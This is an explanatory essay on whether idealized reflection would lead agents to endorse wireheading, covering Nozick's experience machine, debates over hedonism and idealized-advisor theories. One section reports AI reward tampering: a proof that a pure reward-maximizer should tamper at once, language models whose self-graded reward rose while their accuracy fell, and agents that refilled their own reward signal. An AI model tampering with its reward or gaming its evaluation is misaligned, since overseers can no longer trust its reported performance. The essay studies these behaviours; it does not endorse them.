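# Would idealized reflection lead agents to endorse wireheading?

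## What wireheading, the experience machine and idealized reflection are

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain, or on a machine's reward signal, bypassing usual causes such as food, company or finished work. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone should want it. Asking people today does little to settle this, since most have never thought about it for long and nobody has tried a perfected version. It is harder to determine what agents would want if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and had unlimited time to think. Answering that question requires care with terms, because "wireheading", "pleasure" and "reflection" each have several meanings.

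The idea of wireheading goes back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), the discovery came when Olds was giving a rat in an open field brief shocks through an implanted electrode and noticed that it kept going back to where it had last been shocked. Later rats controlled the current themselves, using an apparatus described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958). Stepping on a pedal sent a shock of at most half a second to the rat's brain, and the rat had to let go and press again for another. Rats pressed a pedal that did nothing about 25 times in the first hour and five or fewer times an hour after that. With the electrode in a rewarding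 spot, they pressed 200 times or more in the first hour, and at the most effective sites they reached 7,000 presses an hour.

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, "wireheads" are people who run an electric current into the pleasure centers of their own brains. AI researchers later borrowed the term for machines that interfere with their own reward.

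### Nozick's machine

*The Experience Machine*, a passage in the American philosopher Robert Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), contains the thought experiment usually used to ask people whether they would choose a life of artificially produced experiences. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

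In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick dropped the breaks and asked whether to enter the machine for the rest of your life. The 1974 offer was already "for life", with each program lasting two years, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes it as a two-year offer and the later one as a lifetime offer. The breaks do make a difference. The encyclopedia cites a 2014 study by Dan Weijers in which 9% of the people who refused the 1974 offer gave reasons like how depressing it would be to come out every two years. A hedonist could make the same complaint, because it is about losing pleasure.

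Both versions set conditions, and many later disputes are about whether people obey them. Other people can plug in too, so you don't have to stay outside to look after them. The 1974 text tells readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines, along with any brief distress before plugging in. While inside, you believe it is all really happening. The 1989 text adds that you will not remember having entered, that the providers are friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy, and that an optional random device can add uncertainty. The thought experiment does not depend on whether anyone could build the machine.

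Nozick also rules out comparing the machine with a life of torture. He asks whether plugging in would give you the very best life, or tie for the best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this as a comparison with a life of average pleasantness, and grants that someone with chronic pain or depression might reasonably want the machine. These tests differ because a person who chooses the machine over an average life may still care about reality, only less than about the extra pleasure, whereas Nozick wants to know whether anything besides experience matters at all.

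Nozick also asks readers who would plug into the experience machine to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only because they reasoned that nothing but experience could matter. He thinks this reasoning spoils the test, because it assumes the theory that the thought experiment is supposed to evaluate. A hedonist could answer that reflection is meant to let arguments change our first impulses.

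### Four arrangements that share a name

People use "wireheading" for at least four arrangements, and an argument about one often fails for another.

| Arrangement | What it yields | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | A convincing simulated life | Real contact with people and the world, and real achievement |
| Pure pleasure machine | Constant bliss with no simulated life | All of the above, and even the appearance of it |
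| Reward tampering | A high reading on an AI's own reward signal | The task that the designers wanted done |
| Hedonic maximization of the world | As much pleasure as matter and energy allow | Every other use of those resources, perhaps including existing lives |

The rats' pedal is closer to the pure pleasure machine than to Nozick's tank. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, would choose whichever device gives more of it. But hedonism is only one of the mental-state theories, which hold that only how life feels from the inside matters to well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person believes they are getting what they want. By that standard, life in the experience machine would go very well, while a life of bliss that leaves no room for beliefs about one's life would go badly.

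Reward tampering is the artificial form of wireheading. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward, which other software computes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) points out that the agent may have an incentive to alter that software or its output. In one hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always returns the maximum.

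Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, separate this from ordinary reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but captures the goal badly. They also prove a condition under which tampering is optimal. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and depends on what the agent observes, which may differ from the true state of the world. A tampering action is always available and always yields an observed reward of 1, while honest work yields at most *r* < 1. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Tampering forever then yields a total discounted reward of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most that any behavior can achieve. Doing one honest step first yields at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − *r*. The best policy is therefore to tamper at once, however much the agent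 cares about the future.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to an agent whose sole standard is the reward it receives. Such an agent has no other way to judge whether that reward is worth having.

Africa and Ting then trained two small language models that graded themselves, with those grades as their reward. On one-sentence news summaries, the reward for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. Trained agents can also end up tampering when it is the worse policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that earned reward for relieving a simulated need and could also refill the signal themselves. Solving the task was the better policy at every setting the researchers checked, yet the agents ended up relieving their needs without solving it. A modest penalty for refilling was enough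 to return them to the task, so their behavior looks more like a quirk of training than a considered preference. Neither study depends on the agent feeling anything, so a high reward signal may involve no pleasure.

The last row of the table concerns the world. Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) uses "hedonium" to mean computing hardware optimized to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. The Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses. If a civilization devoted even a modest share of a galaxy to hedonium, everything that humans and animals feel would be negligible by comparison, counting only pleasure and pain. Unlike the two machines, hedonium need not give any pleasure to whoever decides to make it.

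### What hedonism does and doesn't claim

Nozick's machine is a challenge to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain, in themselves, make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Heathwood's *Hedonism* explains that, on this view, friendship, knowledge and art can still be very good for people, as long as their value lies in the enjoyment they bring. Hedonism also doesn't imply that people should aim at pleasure in daily life, since some people enjoy life most when they aim at other things.

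Two other doctrines share the name. Psychological hedonism holds that people only ever pursue their own pleasure, and want everything else as a means to it. Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that everyone ought to bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain for all. Psychological hedonism is easy to confuse with claims about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by declaring that pain and pleasure determine both what people do and what they ought to do. Someone who turns down the experience machine because they want a real marriage seems to be a plain counterexample to psychological hedonism, but hedonism about value could still be true, and they may have chosen the worse life for themselves.

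Utilitarianism and hedonism about well-being can have different implications for whether someone should enter the machine. A hedonistic utilitarian should usually refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that by staying outside, that person might persuade two others to plug in, and two blissful lives are better than one. If the same utilitarian controlled a galaxy, the doctrine would tend to favor creating hedonium.

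It is just as consistent to do the reverse, accepting the machine for oneself while objecting to a universe of hedonium. Heathwood distinguishes what is good for a person from what makes the world better, and recalls an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Two universes contain equal amounts of pleasure, pain, virtue and vice, but in one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other the vicious are happy and the virtuous miserable. Ross thought the first clearly better. Someone can agree with Ross and still accept the machine because they think pleasure is the only thing good for any individual.

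One theory holds that pleasure is a distinctive feeling, in which case a machine could in principle give someone pleasure they were indifferent to. Another holds that an experience is pleasant because the person having it likes it or wants it for its own sake. On that theory, the machine could not give them pleasure they were indifferent to, though it might make an experience pleasant by changing what they like.

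### What idealized reflection means

Philosophers appeal to idealized reflection because what people want often rests on mistakes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds up the idea in steps. The simplest view is that a thing is good for you if you desire it. This fails because you may desire a strong drug without knowing what it does to people over the years. The next view is that a thing is good for you if you would desire it knowing all its consequences. But information is no use to someone who can't take it in, so a further version also requires the ability to understand it, experience of the lives on offer, and instrumental rationality, which means skill in fitting means to ends.

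After this much idealization, the person who has the desires is hardly you. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated laborer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and loves proving hard theorems. The counterpart's wish to spend the day proving theorems is very weak evidence of what would be good for the laborer.

The philosopher Peter Railton tries to get around this by making the idealized self an advisor. In the formula that Shemmer quotes, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of thought or instrumental reasoning. In the version quoted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of Railton's essays, X is good for the actual person, A, if the idealized person, A+, would want A to want X. Zhuang (2025), in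 *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. The idealized Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he wants the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

The same test applies to the experience machine as to the milk. The question is whether A+, knowing exactly what the tank offers and what A would give up by entering it, would want A to want to enter, not whether A+ would like to enter. The answer doesn't follow from Railton's formula alone, because its conditions remove ignorance and bad reasoning but don't require A+ to care about reality or pleasure.

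Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a version for humanity as a whole, in which an AI would act on what people would agree that they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. For a single mind, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the process as knowing more, considering more arguments, and gaining self-knowledge and some self-control. This is somewhat broader than Railton's formula because it includes hearing new moral arguments as well as learning new facts.

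### Choosing, craving and endorsing

Choosing wireheading means taking it when offered. Craving it means feeling a pull toward it, whatever one thinks of that pull. Endorsing it means approving of it on reflection, which on Railton's model means that A+ would want A to want it. As Yudkowsky writes, "We may want things we don't want to want." For example, a smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing the urge would go away craves and chooses the cigarette without endorsing it.

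Conversely, someone might conclude after long thought that life in the machine would be best for them, and still refuse out of fear or because their children need them. Nozick set his conditions partly to exclude such considerations, but a yes or no answer alone doesn't show whether they still influenced the choice.

The rat experiments therefore do little to settle whether an agent would endorse wireheading on reflection. Olds checked whether the pressing was more than a compulsion in a cramped box, and found that rats would learn a maze to reach the pedal, improving from day to day. That is good evidence of a strong drive, but endorsement requires an agent that can step back from its drives and judge them.

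Someone already wired up, whose brain the current has altered, might sincerely say that it was the right decision. Whether that approval counts depends on how they came to it. It resembles the approval of Railton's advisor if they learned what bliss is like and judged it worth what they gave up, but not if the current simply produced the approval. The two cases may be hard to tell apart in practice, since knowing what such bliss is like may well require having had it.

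### The question, stated exactly

The answer may depend on which agent is reflecting, which kind of wireheading it is considering, and whether it would want that wireheading for itself or for the world. The agent might be one person, humanity deciding together, or an artificial system whose goals may have nothing to do with pleasure. The wireheading might be any of the four kinds in the table. A yes in one case does not imply a yes in another. The dispute is about devoting a whole life or a whole world to wireheading, not about occasional use. Nozick had no objection to plugging in for a while and thought it might even teach a person something.

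The question has three main answers. The first is that reflection leads to hedonism, because agents who see through the errors and habits that make other things seem valuable in themselves will favor whatever contains the most pleasure. The second is that a fully informed agent would still want truth, achievement and real relationships after reflection, and so would reject wireheading. The third is that reflection gives no single answer, because the result depends on what the agent valued to begin with and on how it reflects.

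## The case that reflection leads to hedonism

Nearly everyone grants that pleasure is good. Hedonists who think reflection leads to their view must also show that nothing else is good in itself, and that the many people who would refuse Nozick's experience machine are making a mistake that further reflection would correct. They have tried to do this by asking what a fully informed person would want, by questioning whether our other values are justified, and by arguing that what we never feel can't do us any good.

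### What full foresight would change

Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, a nineteenth-century defense of utilitarianism, defines a person's good on the whole as what they would now desire and seek if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Sidgwick didn't equate a person's good with whatever they actually want, because people want champagne that will disagree with them, and want revenge when they would do better to make peace. They often know this at the time, but they don't "fore-feel" the bad effects they foresee, so the knowledge does little to weaken the desire. His definition therefore requires a perfect forecast that is "emotional as well as intellectual".

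The word "now" matters because Sidgwick rejected a simpler test, whether the person ends up regretting the choice. Some conduct changes what people want, so that they come to prefer a lesser good and never realize it. He thought it all the worse for someone to live until death "the life of a contented pig" when they might have been something better. Sidgwick was a hedonist, but he raised the same worry that critics of wireheading have. On his test, a satisfied wirehead's testimony doesn't show that the choice was good for them. The choice has to be judged by what they would want beforehand, while they can still imagine both lives in full.

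This definition doesn't mention pleasure. Someone with perfect foresight might compare the bliss with the marriage and want the marriage. Sidgwick called the definition admissible, and noted that it turns a person's good into a matter of fact about their desires, with no "dictate of Reason" in it. But he preferred to say that my good is what I would desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I had only my own existence to consider. This makes more room for hedonism. Under the first definition, one informed person who still wanted truth for its own sake would be enough to refute hedonism as a theory of everyone's good, but under the one Sidgwick preferred, that person may be wrong to want it.

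According to Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), the American philosopher Richard Brandt held that something is good for you if you would desire it when "fully and vividly informed", and that only happiness meets this condition. This is one of the most direct statements of the claim that reflection leads to hedonism. It is also a very strong claim about human psychology. Brandt himself suggested that pleasure could instill a desire for knowledge so strong that a person would regularly give up pleasure to learn more. For his view to hold, full information would have to remove that desire, and it isn't obvious why it would.

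### The cool hour

Sidgwick admitted that people prefer some things to pleasant feelings. One man would rather know a painful truth than half-believe comfortable fictions, and another would take freedom and poverty over luxurious servitude. Sidgwick concluded that such people want a relation between themselves and something outside their minds. If the first man later learns that his "truth" was false, he will think he chose badly, even though this discovery can't change how he felt at the time. Hedonists therefore knew of this objection about a century before Nozick made much the same point with his experience machine.

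Sidgwick thought these preferences don't hold up when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he took from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. In his view, we can justify the importance we give to truth or freedom only by pointing to the happiness they bring to sentient beings. Knowing the truth, considered apart from anyone's experience of it, seemed to him no more desirable in itself than a material object that no mind ever encounters.

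He supported this verdict by looking at what people praise. They are most impressed by knowledge when it has proved useful. When a line of research comes under serious attack, as vivisection did in his day, both sides argue about its benefits and the suffering it causes. Few people would keep admiring a form of government if they were certain it did nothing for anyone's happiness.

Sidgwick offered three explanations for why the view that pleasure is the only good conflicts with common sense. The word "pleasure" brings to mind the coarser kinds. People also assume that a hedonist wants to pursue his own pleasure at everyone else's expense. Finally, people tend to get more pleasure when they aim at something else, so it makes sense for them to care about truth and beauty for their own sake, even if pleasure ultimately justifies their caring.

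Finally, Sidgwick challenged anyone who thinks that truth, beauty and freedom are good in themselves to explain how to weigh them against each other and against happiness. He had never found a method worth taking seriously. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't do much to prove hedonism. People regularly weigh honesty against a friend's feelings without a formula, and perhaps there is no exact way to compare values.

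G. E. Moore found a more serious problem in the chapter on hedonism in *Principia Ethica* (1903). When someone enjoys a beautiful painting, Sidgwick finds no value in the contemplation without the pleasure, and infers that the pleasure alone is as valuable as the two together. That follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and Moore denied that it always is. Pleasure might have little value alone but a great deal when someone takes it in something beautiful.

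To find V(P), we also have to isolate the pleasure, which Sidgwick never did. Moore asked whether consciousness of pleasure and "absolutely nothing else", in whatever quantity, would be a very good thing, and he was sure that it wouldn't. The case he describes is more or less the pure pleasure machine.

Moore is right about the logic, and his point blocks the inference. It doesn't show that hedonism is false, because the value of a whole might still equal the sum of the values of its parts, and the question would then depend on how we judge pleasure in isolation. Moore and Sidgwick disagreed about that. Both appealed, in the same words, to the "sober judgment of reflective persons", and both were confident that it supported them. If two such careful philosophers can reflect calmly and reach opposite answers, hedonists need something better than intuition. Several later hedonists have tried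 to discredit the intuitions instead.

### What introspection can show

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu concedes that hedonism is counterintuitive, but he doesn't think this should trouble us, because moral intuition has so often been wrong. When two people disagree about an objective moral question, at least one of them is wrong. People have disagreed about slavery, genocide, sex, the treatment of animals and much else, so many moral beliefs have been false. He concludes that the processes that produce most moral beliefs are unreliable, and that we should keep only the beliefs that come from a process we have good reason to trust.

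One of Sinhababu's examples is the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Nobody in the poem thinks the killings worth avenging. Sinhababu argues that even if we think the Greeks were wrong and we are right, we should expect our own moral beliefs to contain the errors that are so common in everyone else's. He compares this to believing you have an appendix because doctors have found them in other people, though you have probably never seen your own.

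Sinhababu exempts only one process, phenomenal introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like. He thinks that just as someone looking at a lemon can tell that the experience of yellow is bright, someone enjoying a massage can tell that the pleasure is good. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something nice and is convinced again. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* compares the method to Galileo's telescope, which had proved reliable for distant things on Earth, so it was reasonable to believe what it showed of Jupiter. Introspection is reliable about non-moral features of experience, such as how loud a sound seems, so he argues that we should believe it about goodness too.

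In a 2022 comment on the forum post *New Guest Essays on Hedonism*, Michael St. Jules points out that introspection doesn't lead tranquilists, who think pleasure matters only as relief from suffering or craving, to believe that pleasure is good. Sinhababu attributes disagreement about pleasure to interference from less reliable processes, as when guilt about sex leads someone to think that sexual pleasure is bad. That is plausible for guilt, but it is harder to say what is interfering with tranquilists, who may enjoy chocolate as much as anyone and deny only that the enjoyment makes the world better.

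Bramble (2016), another hedonist, also has reason to distrust introspection. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, he agrees with Sinhababu that pleasure is a quality that experiences have in themselves, so he has to explain why lying on a warm beach and drinking a cold beer don't seem to share any feeling. He argues that people are bad at observing their own experience. He cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sincerely denies being angry about the dishes while his wife sees the anger in his face, and Daniel Haybron, who thinks people often can't tell whether their experience is even pleasant. Sinhababu replies to Schwitzgebel that we can at least tell when we are in serious pain, which is surely right. But introspection is a weak basis for a theory of value if it is reliable about serious pain and unreliable about much else.

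It is also unclear how anyone could observe goodness. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* that if the goodness of pleasure is a fact beyond the natural facts, then being directly acquainted with your pleasure would acquaint you only with a natural property, not with the pleasure's goodness.

Sinhababu avoids this by saying that goodness and pleasure are the same thing, as water and H2O are. But he accepts that someone can recognize a thing under one description and not the other, as people recognized water long before anyone detected hydrogen in it. The identity therefore needs its own argument. He argues that something is good if it should please every possible being that has moral feelings, and that a feeling is as it should be when it is accurate. Pleasure can be accurate for all those beings only about something it resembles, which is pleasure. However, many feelings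 seem accurate without resembling their objects, such as fear of a bear.

Suppose Sinhababu is right that introspection shows that pleasure is good. Heathwood points out in his survey of hedonism that any argument for the theory has to be an argument against the intrinsic value of everything else. Introspection can't provide one. Sinhababu himself says that it produces no beliefs about anything outside experience, so if friendship or knowledge did have intrinsic value, introspection wouldn't reveal it. That leaves his claim that our other moral beliefs come from unreliable processes, which would undermine our grounds for those beliefs without giving us a reason to think they are false.

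Sinhababu ends the first of his two papers by doubting other values without denying them. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he concludes that pleasure is "probably the only good thing". His premises support only the first, more cautious conclusion.

The difference could matter to someone deciding whether to enter the machine. Suppose the machine offers extra pleasure worth *b*. After reflection, the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that contact with reality has value in itself, and that value would be *r*. If we can measure these values on one scale, the machine is the better bet when *b* > *pr*. If *p* is 10%, the agent should plug in when *r* is five times *b* and stay out when *r* is twenty times *b*. When the two lives feel exactly alike, *b* is zero and any doubt about hedonism favors reality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the freebie problem.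 So an agent whom Sinhababu's argument leads only to doubt that reality has value in itself may still choose the machine, but only if the extra pleasure is great enough.

### Whether evolution discredits everything except pleasure

Hedonists can also appeal to evolution. Natural selection favors whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, including true beliefs about where to find food, so we should expect to be fairly good at locating it. But knowing what is ultimately valuable has no such obvious use. If natural selection gave us our concern for achievement or family loyalty, it would have done so whether or not those things were good in themselves, so we would be right about their value only by coincidence.

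Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), their book on Sidgwick. Bramble lists them among the philosophers who have suggested that we should disregard our intuitions against the experience machine because they come from evolution or from conditioning by pleasure. Selection could have produced such intuitions, since an ancestor who was satisfied with feeling that the hunt had succeeded, and didn't much care whether it had, would soon have gone hungry.

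De Lazari-Radek and Singer have a second explanation, which applies to cases in which two lives feel identical but only one is real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they attribute most people's preference for the real life to moral judgment. The person in the real world contributes something to it, while the person in the machine doesn't, and they think we mistake this moral difference for a difference in how well the two lives go. Attachment to the status quo may also explain some refusals of the original machine.

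The obvious reply is that pleasure evolved too. Pleasure gets animals to eat and mate, and an animal indifferent to pleasure would have done less of both. If we have less reason to believe that knowledge is good because valuing it was useful, we should have less reason to believe that pleasure is good for the same reason.

Sinhababu answers that the belief in pleasure's goodness is a byproduct of introspection, which evolved to be accurate. Creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed false beliefs about their surroundings and died out.

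Selection may well have made animals accurate about whether they were feeling pleasure, but it would also have made them treat pleasure as worth having even if pleasure had no value. We can therefore explain why people believe "this is good" without assuming that they are usually right, although we can't do the same for "this is pleasant". Sinhababu can reply that being pleasant and being good are the same thing, but that repeats the identity claim.

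A hedonist could say instead that the badness of agony is obvious to anyone who is in it. Most people would agree, and they may well be right. Doubting that fame matters is easier than doubting that agony matters while you are in it. But this argument relies on a strong conviction, and the hedonist's opponents have strong convictions too. At most, it shows that we can be more confident that pleasure and pain matter than that other things do. If that were enough to dismiss all other values, an AI that learned human values would have to discard most of what it learned.

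### Where the other desires came from

Silverstein makes a similar case using the history of a single life. He first questions how Nozick gets from the fact that we care about more than our experiences to the conclusion that more than our experiences is good for us. Silverstein thinks the gap is easy to miss because "matters" can mean either that we care about something or that it is good for us. He imagines a world in which tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everyone crave them. These people desire smoking for its own sake, get no enjoyment from it, and refuse a cure. Yet it is hard to believe that smoking makes their lives go better.

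Silverstein, drawing on Brandt and Railton, argues that people want contact with reality because they have learned to. When acting on a desire brings happiness, the desire grows stronger, and when it brings misery, the desire weakens. For example, someone studies philosophy because it is fun, comes to want it for its own sake, and would carry on for a while even if the fun stopped. In ordinary life, deception almost always ends in suffering, so people become strongly attached to the truth. That attachment serves them well until someone offers them an experience machine, where being deceived would not make them less happy. Railton writes that confidence in ends other than happiness might "be undermined by reflection upon how those other ends came to seem desirable".

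The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein needs psychological hedonism to be true, although most people's refusal of the machine counts against it. But his claim is about where desires come from, and it doesn't require that people always aim at pleasure. He expects people to want reality for its own sake and to refuse the machine. He also says that happiness need only be a large source of desires, not the only one. The encyclopedia's stronger objection is that his claim is a testable one about psychology, and that without evidence it is speculative to give pleasure such a large role in the refusals.

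Even if Silverstein's psychology is right, it doesn't establish his conclusion. He argues that all our desires point toward happiness, and that the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself. A more mundane explanation is that animals with a reward system learn this way. A child who learns arithmetic to get sweets can still get the right answers, and desires we learn through happiness may likewise be for things that are good in themselves. And if happiness were the only good because it shaped our other desires, the same reasoning would make leaving descendants the only good, because natural selection shaped our capacity for happiness, and hardly anyone would accept that on reflection.

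Silverstein's most helpful example comes from John Stuart Mill. People first want money for what it buys, and some end up wanting the money more than anything they could buy with it. A miser who thought about how this happened might well feel foolish and start spending. Some people who love the truth might feel equally foolish on learning how that love began, but others would think they had been lucky in their upbringing.

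### What you never feel

Bramble thinks the best reason to be a hedonist is what he calls the experience requirement, which is simpler than any of these. On this view, something can benefit or harm you only if it affects what your experience is like.

The chapter *Hedonism* in *The Routledge Handbook of the Philosophy of Well-Being* (2015) illustrates the appeal of hedonism with an example. Your brother has moved to Australia, and you and he can't contact each other. In a single day he enjoys a party, breaks his arm, and hears that he is dying of cancer, then that the doctors can cure it. If his fortunes were part of your well-being, your life would have got better and worse all day without your noticing.

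For people who don't find this convincing, Bramble offers an argument that nothing can benefit you without affecting your experience. If fame or success could, he reasons, it could also benefit you after your death, but nothing can benefit the dead. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson led unhappy lives, partly because hardly anyone appreciated their work, and both became enormously famous after they died. If posthumous fame were good for people, we would have to say that their lives were not so unfortunate after all, and we don't say that.

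Bramble admits that posthumous benefits might exist and be too small to outweigh so much misery, though he can't think of a principled reason why they would always be small. His other premise looks weaker, because many of the goods that hedonists want to rule out need a living participant. Nobody can understand a theorem or be a friend while dead. An opponent can therefore agree that benefits stop at death, but say they stop because knowing and befriending stop, whether or not anyone feels a difference.

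The *Hedonism* chapter also suggests that the experience requirement may be so close to hedonism that arguing from one to the other is circular. The phrase "good for you" can mean that something adds to your well-being, or that it is good from your point of view. Plausibly, nothing is good from your point of view unless you are aware of it, but it doesn't follow that things you are unaware of can't add to your well-being.

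Even if we accept the requirement, it gives us only a mental-state theory, on which only experiences matter. To reach hedonism, Bramble also has to show that only pleasures and pains matter among experiences, a step he says he takes for granted. Someone who values the experience of seeing how things fit together, even when it is not pleasant, can accept everything he says about the dead without being a hedonist.

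### What a reflective hedonist would choose

Even if someone became a hedonist about their own well-being after long reflection, it isn't clear that they would want to be a wirehead.

Bramble doubts that Nozick's machine could supply the full pleasures of love. His example is the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero has lived since birth among skilled actors and is miserable until he meets a woman who really cares about him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this doubt contradicts Nozick's stipulation that the machine can give you the experience of being loved. Bramble accepts that if a machine could supply those pleasures, plugging in would be best for you.

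Bramble's argument is stronger against the pure pleasure machine. In his view, a pleasure that feels no different from earlier ones adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes, although it may help a person get through to the next new one. If someone's morning coffee really gives the same pleasure every day, only the first day's pleasure adds anything in itself. A device that produced the same unchanging pleasure for fifty years would therefore add very little after the start, and a hedonist who shares Bramble's view would turn it down.

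Many hedonists would not accept this. Roger Crisp's definition of hedonism in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* includes the claim that pleasures are good only because they are pleasant. On that definition, if the thousandth cup is as pleasant as the first, it is just as good. So whether reflection would favor the pure pleasure machine depends partly on which kind of hedonism it leads to.

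Hedonism about well-being leaves open what you should do. Silverstein thinks a life in the experience machine might go very well for the person living it and still lack moral or aesthetic value, or fall short of what a human being can be. Someone who agreed with him could refuse to enter and still be a hedonist about well-being.

Sidgwick also argued that if my happiness is good, anyone else's equal happiness must be equally good, so it can be reasonable for me to sacrifice my own for greater happiness elsewhere. A hedonistic utilitarian would therefore stay out of the tank. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reasoning would plausibly stop applying only if every other sentient being were already inside and there were no duties to future generations.

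These reasons for staying out disappear when the choice is about everyone at once, because nobody would be left outside to help. Sidgwick thought that if all sentient beings could act collectively, it would be reasonable for them to aim only at their own happiness. He advised people to pursue truth and beauty for their own sake because human beings are happier that way, but this reason might not apply to minds designed to enjoy themselves. A civilization that followed hedonism to the point of creating hedonium would preserve existing people only if they produced pleasure efficiently.

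The British philosopher David Pearce writes on his website, HedWeb, that "we need to reprogram the biosphere" and not focus on a single species, because he thinks a young elephant suffers as much from being eaten alive as a human toddler would. He hopes to replace suffering with richly varied bliss, in minds that go on thinking and exploring, rather than with one uniform stimulation.

Pearce's picture is attractive, but hedonism alone does not easily justify its variety. People need variety because they get bored, but a mind could be engineered not to. Bramble's rule about repeated pleasures would justify variety within each life, but it gives no reason for one life to differ from another. A galaxy filled with copies of a single varied life would satisfy it. Pearce could argue that diverse minds would be happier, or that a uniform world would be more fragile. If he would still want variety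 even if neither were true, he values something besides pleasure.

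## The case that reflective agents would refuse

Nozick thought that anyone who considered the experience machine carefully would find that they care about more than how their life feels. He named three other things people care about, then imagined other machines to test whether his list was complete. If he was right, and those three things are valuable, a fully informed agent could know exactly how pleasant life in the machine would be and still refuse to enter it.

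### Three reasons for staying out

Nozick's first reason is that people want to act, and the machine gives them only the feeling of acting. In some cases, he thinks, we want the experience only because we first want to do the thing. Someone who longs to write a great novel would get only the experience of writing one. Nozick asks why we want to do things rather than merely experience them, but does not answer the question.

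His second reason is that we want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thinks someone who has floated in the tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", with no fact about whether they are brave or witty, so he calls plugging in a kind of suicide. His third reason is that the machine confines us to a world that people have made, while many of us want to stay open to a deeper reality. He suggests that this explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that deeper reality.

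The first two reasons depend on how the machine works. In the 1974 version, you choose your experiences in advance, so you have nothing left to decide once inside. In 1989 Nozick remarked that a person on the machine would not seem to make any choices. But a machine could respond to its user, as a video game does. A user who ran into a simulated fire to save a simulated child, believing both were real, would be making a choice, and it would be odd to deny that they were brave. The third reason still applies to a responsive machine, but an agent might conclude on reflection that there is no deeper reality to contact. They would then be left with the simpler wish to live among people and things that exist whether or not they are looking at them.

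### Machines that supply what is missing

Nozick's transformation machine turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, as long as you remain you. If only experience and character mattered, you could make yourself brave and kind, then enter the experience machine and lose nothing. Nozick is sure that nobody would do this. He also imagines an experience machine that provides only experiences that sort of person could have, to answer the objection that people would refuse only because the experiences didn't match who they were.

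Perhaps we also want to make a difference. The result machine produces in the world any result that you would have produced, and adds your contribution to joint projects. Together, the three machines would give you a wonderful inner life, an admirable character and real results, such as cured patients. Nozick doesn't work through this combination, but he finds such machines disturbing because they live our lives for us. He suggests that we want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

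Eliminating candidates this way can show that a list is incomplete, because if you would still refuse a machine that supplied everything on it, something else must matter to you. But you might have refused every machine for that same reason, so your refusals don't show that each thing on the list mattered. The cases also get harder to judge as they get stranger. For example, a doctor who cares about her patients might be delighted with a result machine.

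In 1989 Nozick added a shared tank, in which everyone receives a matching piece of the same illusion. He thought this less objectionable than being alone in a tank, but still objectionable. If the shared illusion responds to what each person does, your friends in it are real people who answer you, and only the surroundings are false. Many people who would refuse the solitary tank might accept the shared one, which suggests that much of what they value in reality is other people.

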